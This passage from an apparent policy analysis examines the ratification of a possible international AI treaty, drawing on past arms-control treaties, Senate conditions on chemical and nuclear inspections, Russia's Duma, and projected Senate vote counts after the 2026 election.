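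The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presidents' reputations. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 than in 1972, and worse in 2010 than in 2002. Bush's treaty also relied on inspections the Senate had already approved for an older agreement, while New START had new inspection rules. The INF Treaty is a helpful case because it combined a hawkish Republican president with new and very intrusive inspections, and 91 percent of the Republicans who voted were in favor of the treaty.

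Kreps and colleagues also found that Democratic presidents do not ratify arms control agreements at a significantly lower rate than Republican presidents. The difference is mainly in the concessions they must make to win Senate votes and in the size of the majority. As the parties move further apart, the concessions required grow, which gives Democratic presidents more reason to bypass the Senate with executive agreements.

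For AI, a "hawk" would be a president known for disliking limits on the technology. If President Trump signed an AI treaty after years of opposing regulation, senators could infer that he expected China to comply. A president who had long wanted to slow AI down would need others to vouch for the treaty. The premium might then be more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports.

Few interest groups lobby on arms control, so a president can bargain with a handful of senators. Kreps and colleagues expect more groups to demand concessions in trade policy, where many industries have money at stake. AI would probably resemble trade, so even a hawkish president might have to make many concessions to get a treaty ratified.

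### The conditions attached to chemical inspections

Senators can also demand limits on the inspections themselves. The resolution approving the Chemical Weapons Convention had 28 conditions, and Clinton said it had "unusual breadth and scope" in a message published by the Acronym Institute (1997). Clinton also agreed to merge several foreign policy agencies into the State Department, a change Helms had wanted for years that had little to do with chemical weapons.

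Condition 28, printed in the Congressional Record, requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. A judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to suspect a violation. Routine inspections need a warrant that is easier to obtain.

Another condition requires the president to certify that no sample taken during an inspection will leave the United States. Krepon and colleagues considered this especially damaging because China, Russia and Iran would probably copy it, which would make it harder for the inspectorate to use laboratories it trusts. They report that Clinton's own staff offered the concession before Republicans insisted on it, which suggests that an administration desperate for votes may concede more than it has to.

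The 1998 law implementing the convention included the ban on exporting samples and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that Congress was weakening the treaty just as inspections began. No member requested a challenge inspection anywhere in the convention's first 25 years, so the president's power to refuse one went untested in that period.

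The United States has an even broader exception for nuclear inspections. In 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which gives the agency more information and access than its older agreements do. The Senate approved it in 2004. The protocol has a national security exclusion that lets the United States withhold any activity of direct national security significance, along with related locations and information. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies.

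That exclusion does little harm to the protocol's purpose. The United States accepted inspections mainly to encourage other countries to accept them too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows it to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is not trying to detect American weapons production.

### The same conditions in an AI agreement

An agreement to limit advanced AI would be different because the United States would be one of the main countries under inspection. If the United States could exclude any site with national security significance, the exclusion might cover the projects the agreement was meant to limit.

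Even a small exclusion could be serious. If the government excluded 10,000 H100 chips because a military agency was using them, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans training, in just under three days. This assumes the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

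An agreement could reduce this risk by capping the number of chips each country may exclude and measuring the power those sites use. But a cap high enough to satisfy the armed forces would probably be far too high for a limit as strict as the institute's. A presidential right to refuse individual inspections would have a similar effect, although the other side would at least see each refusal.

Warrants would mostly cause delay. Delay matters more here than in chemical inspections because a company can delete computer records in minutes, while traces of a banned chemical can remain in equipment or soil for a long time. Probable cause would also be hard to show if the only evidence was unusual power use. The warrant rule would do much less harm if inspectors also had continuous remote monitoring, because sensors and cameras already in place could preserve a record while a judge considered the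 request.

The ban on exporting samples might be the easiest condition to accommodate. The closest equivalents to a chemical sample are copies of network traffic, training data or parts of a model, and owners would strongly object to sending any of these abroad. Inspectors could repeat part of a training run inside the United States and report only whether it matched the company's account. It would be hard to find a computer that both sides trusted, since the inspectors could not take the evidence to their own.

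China would presumably insist on the same exceptions for itself, so American inspectors might see less there. Many senators would probably accept this, judging by the chemical weapons treaty, whose supporters agreed to conditions to get the votes they needed.

### Russia's slow approval

A lower voting threshold does not guarantee quick approval. Russia's lower house, the Duma, needs only a majority of its 450 members to approve a treaty, but in 1997 Parachini noted that it was reluctant to ratify three agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. According to Krepon and colleagues, President Boris Yeltsin often promised at summits to ratify treaties and then turned to other matters.

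The US Senate approved START II by 87 to 4 in 1996. The Duma, where Communists were the largest party, postponed its votes when the United States bombed Iraq and then when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty by 288 to 131 in April 2000, after an election had produced a friendlier parliament and Vladimir Putin had become president. The Duma attached conditions about American missile defenses, and the treaty never took effect.

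A week later, the Duma approved the nuclear test ban that the US Senate had rejected six months before. In 2023, at Putin's urging, it voted unanimously to revoke that approval. The Duma had constrained a weak president for years, but it followed a strong one both in approving the treaty and in revoking that approval. China's legislature would probably behave more like the Duma of 2023, so Chinese approval of an AI treaty would be fairly easy to obtain and easy for the leadership to reverse.

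### The Senate elected in November 2026

The Democratic caucus will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who sit with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote and all 56 support an AI treaty, it will need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them.

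The next table applies the Republican vote on each earlier treaty to the new Senate, assuming that every member of the Democratic caucus votes in favor.

| If Republicans voted as they did on | Republicans in favor then | Equivalent in the new Senate | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 91% | 40 | 96 | Approved |
| Chemical weapons | 53% | 23 | 79 | Approved |
| New START | 32% | 14 | 70 | Approved |
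| Disabilities | 17% | 8 | 64 | Rejected |
| Nuclear test ban | 7% | 3 | 59 | Rejected |

An AI treaty could therefore pass with less Republican support than New START received, but it would need more than the disabilities convention had. This is not a forecast, because the Senate can vote only on a treaty that the president submits, and Trump will be president until January 2029.

If Trump did submit one, many Republicans would probably follow him, and the main uncertainty might be whether Democrats wanted to give him a victory. Their record suggests that most would vote for it. In the treaty votes that Kreps and colleagues list, at least 96 percent of Democratic senators supported each US–Soviet or US–Russian arms control agreement signed by a Republican president. But those votes took place between 1972 and 2003, when the parties were less hostile to each other.

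A Democratic president who took office in 2029 would face a harder task, and the Senate will have changed again by then. Even the 56 votes in the table are not certain. In November, Democrats won seats in Mississippi, South Carolina, Kansas and Texas, where an opponent could easily use a vote for foreign inspectors against them. Each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. If all four did, the treaty would need 15 Republicans, one more than in the New START example.
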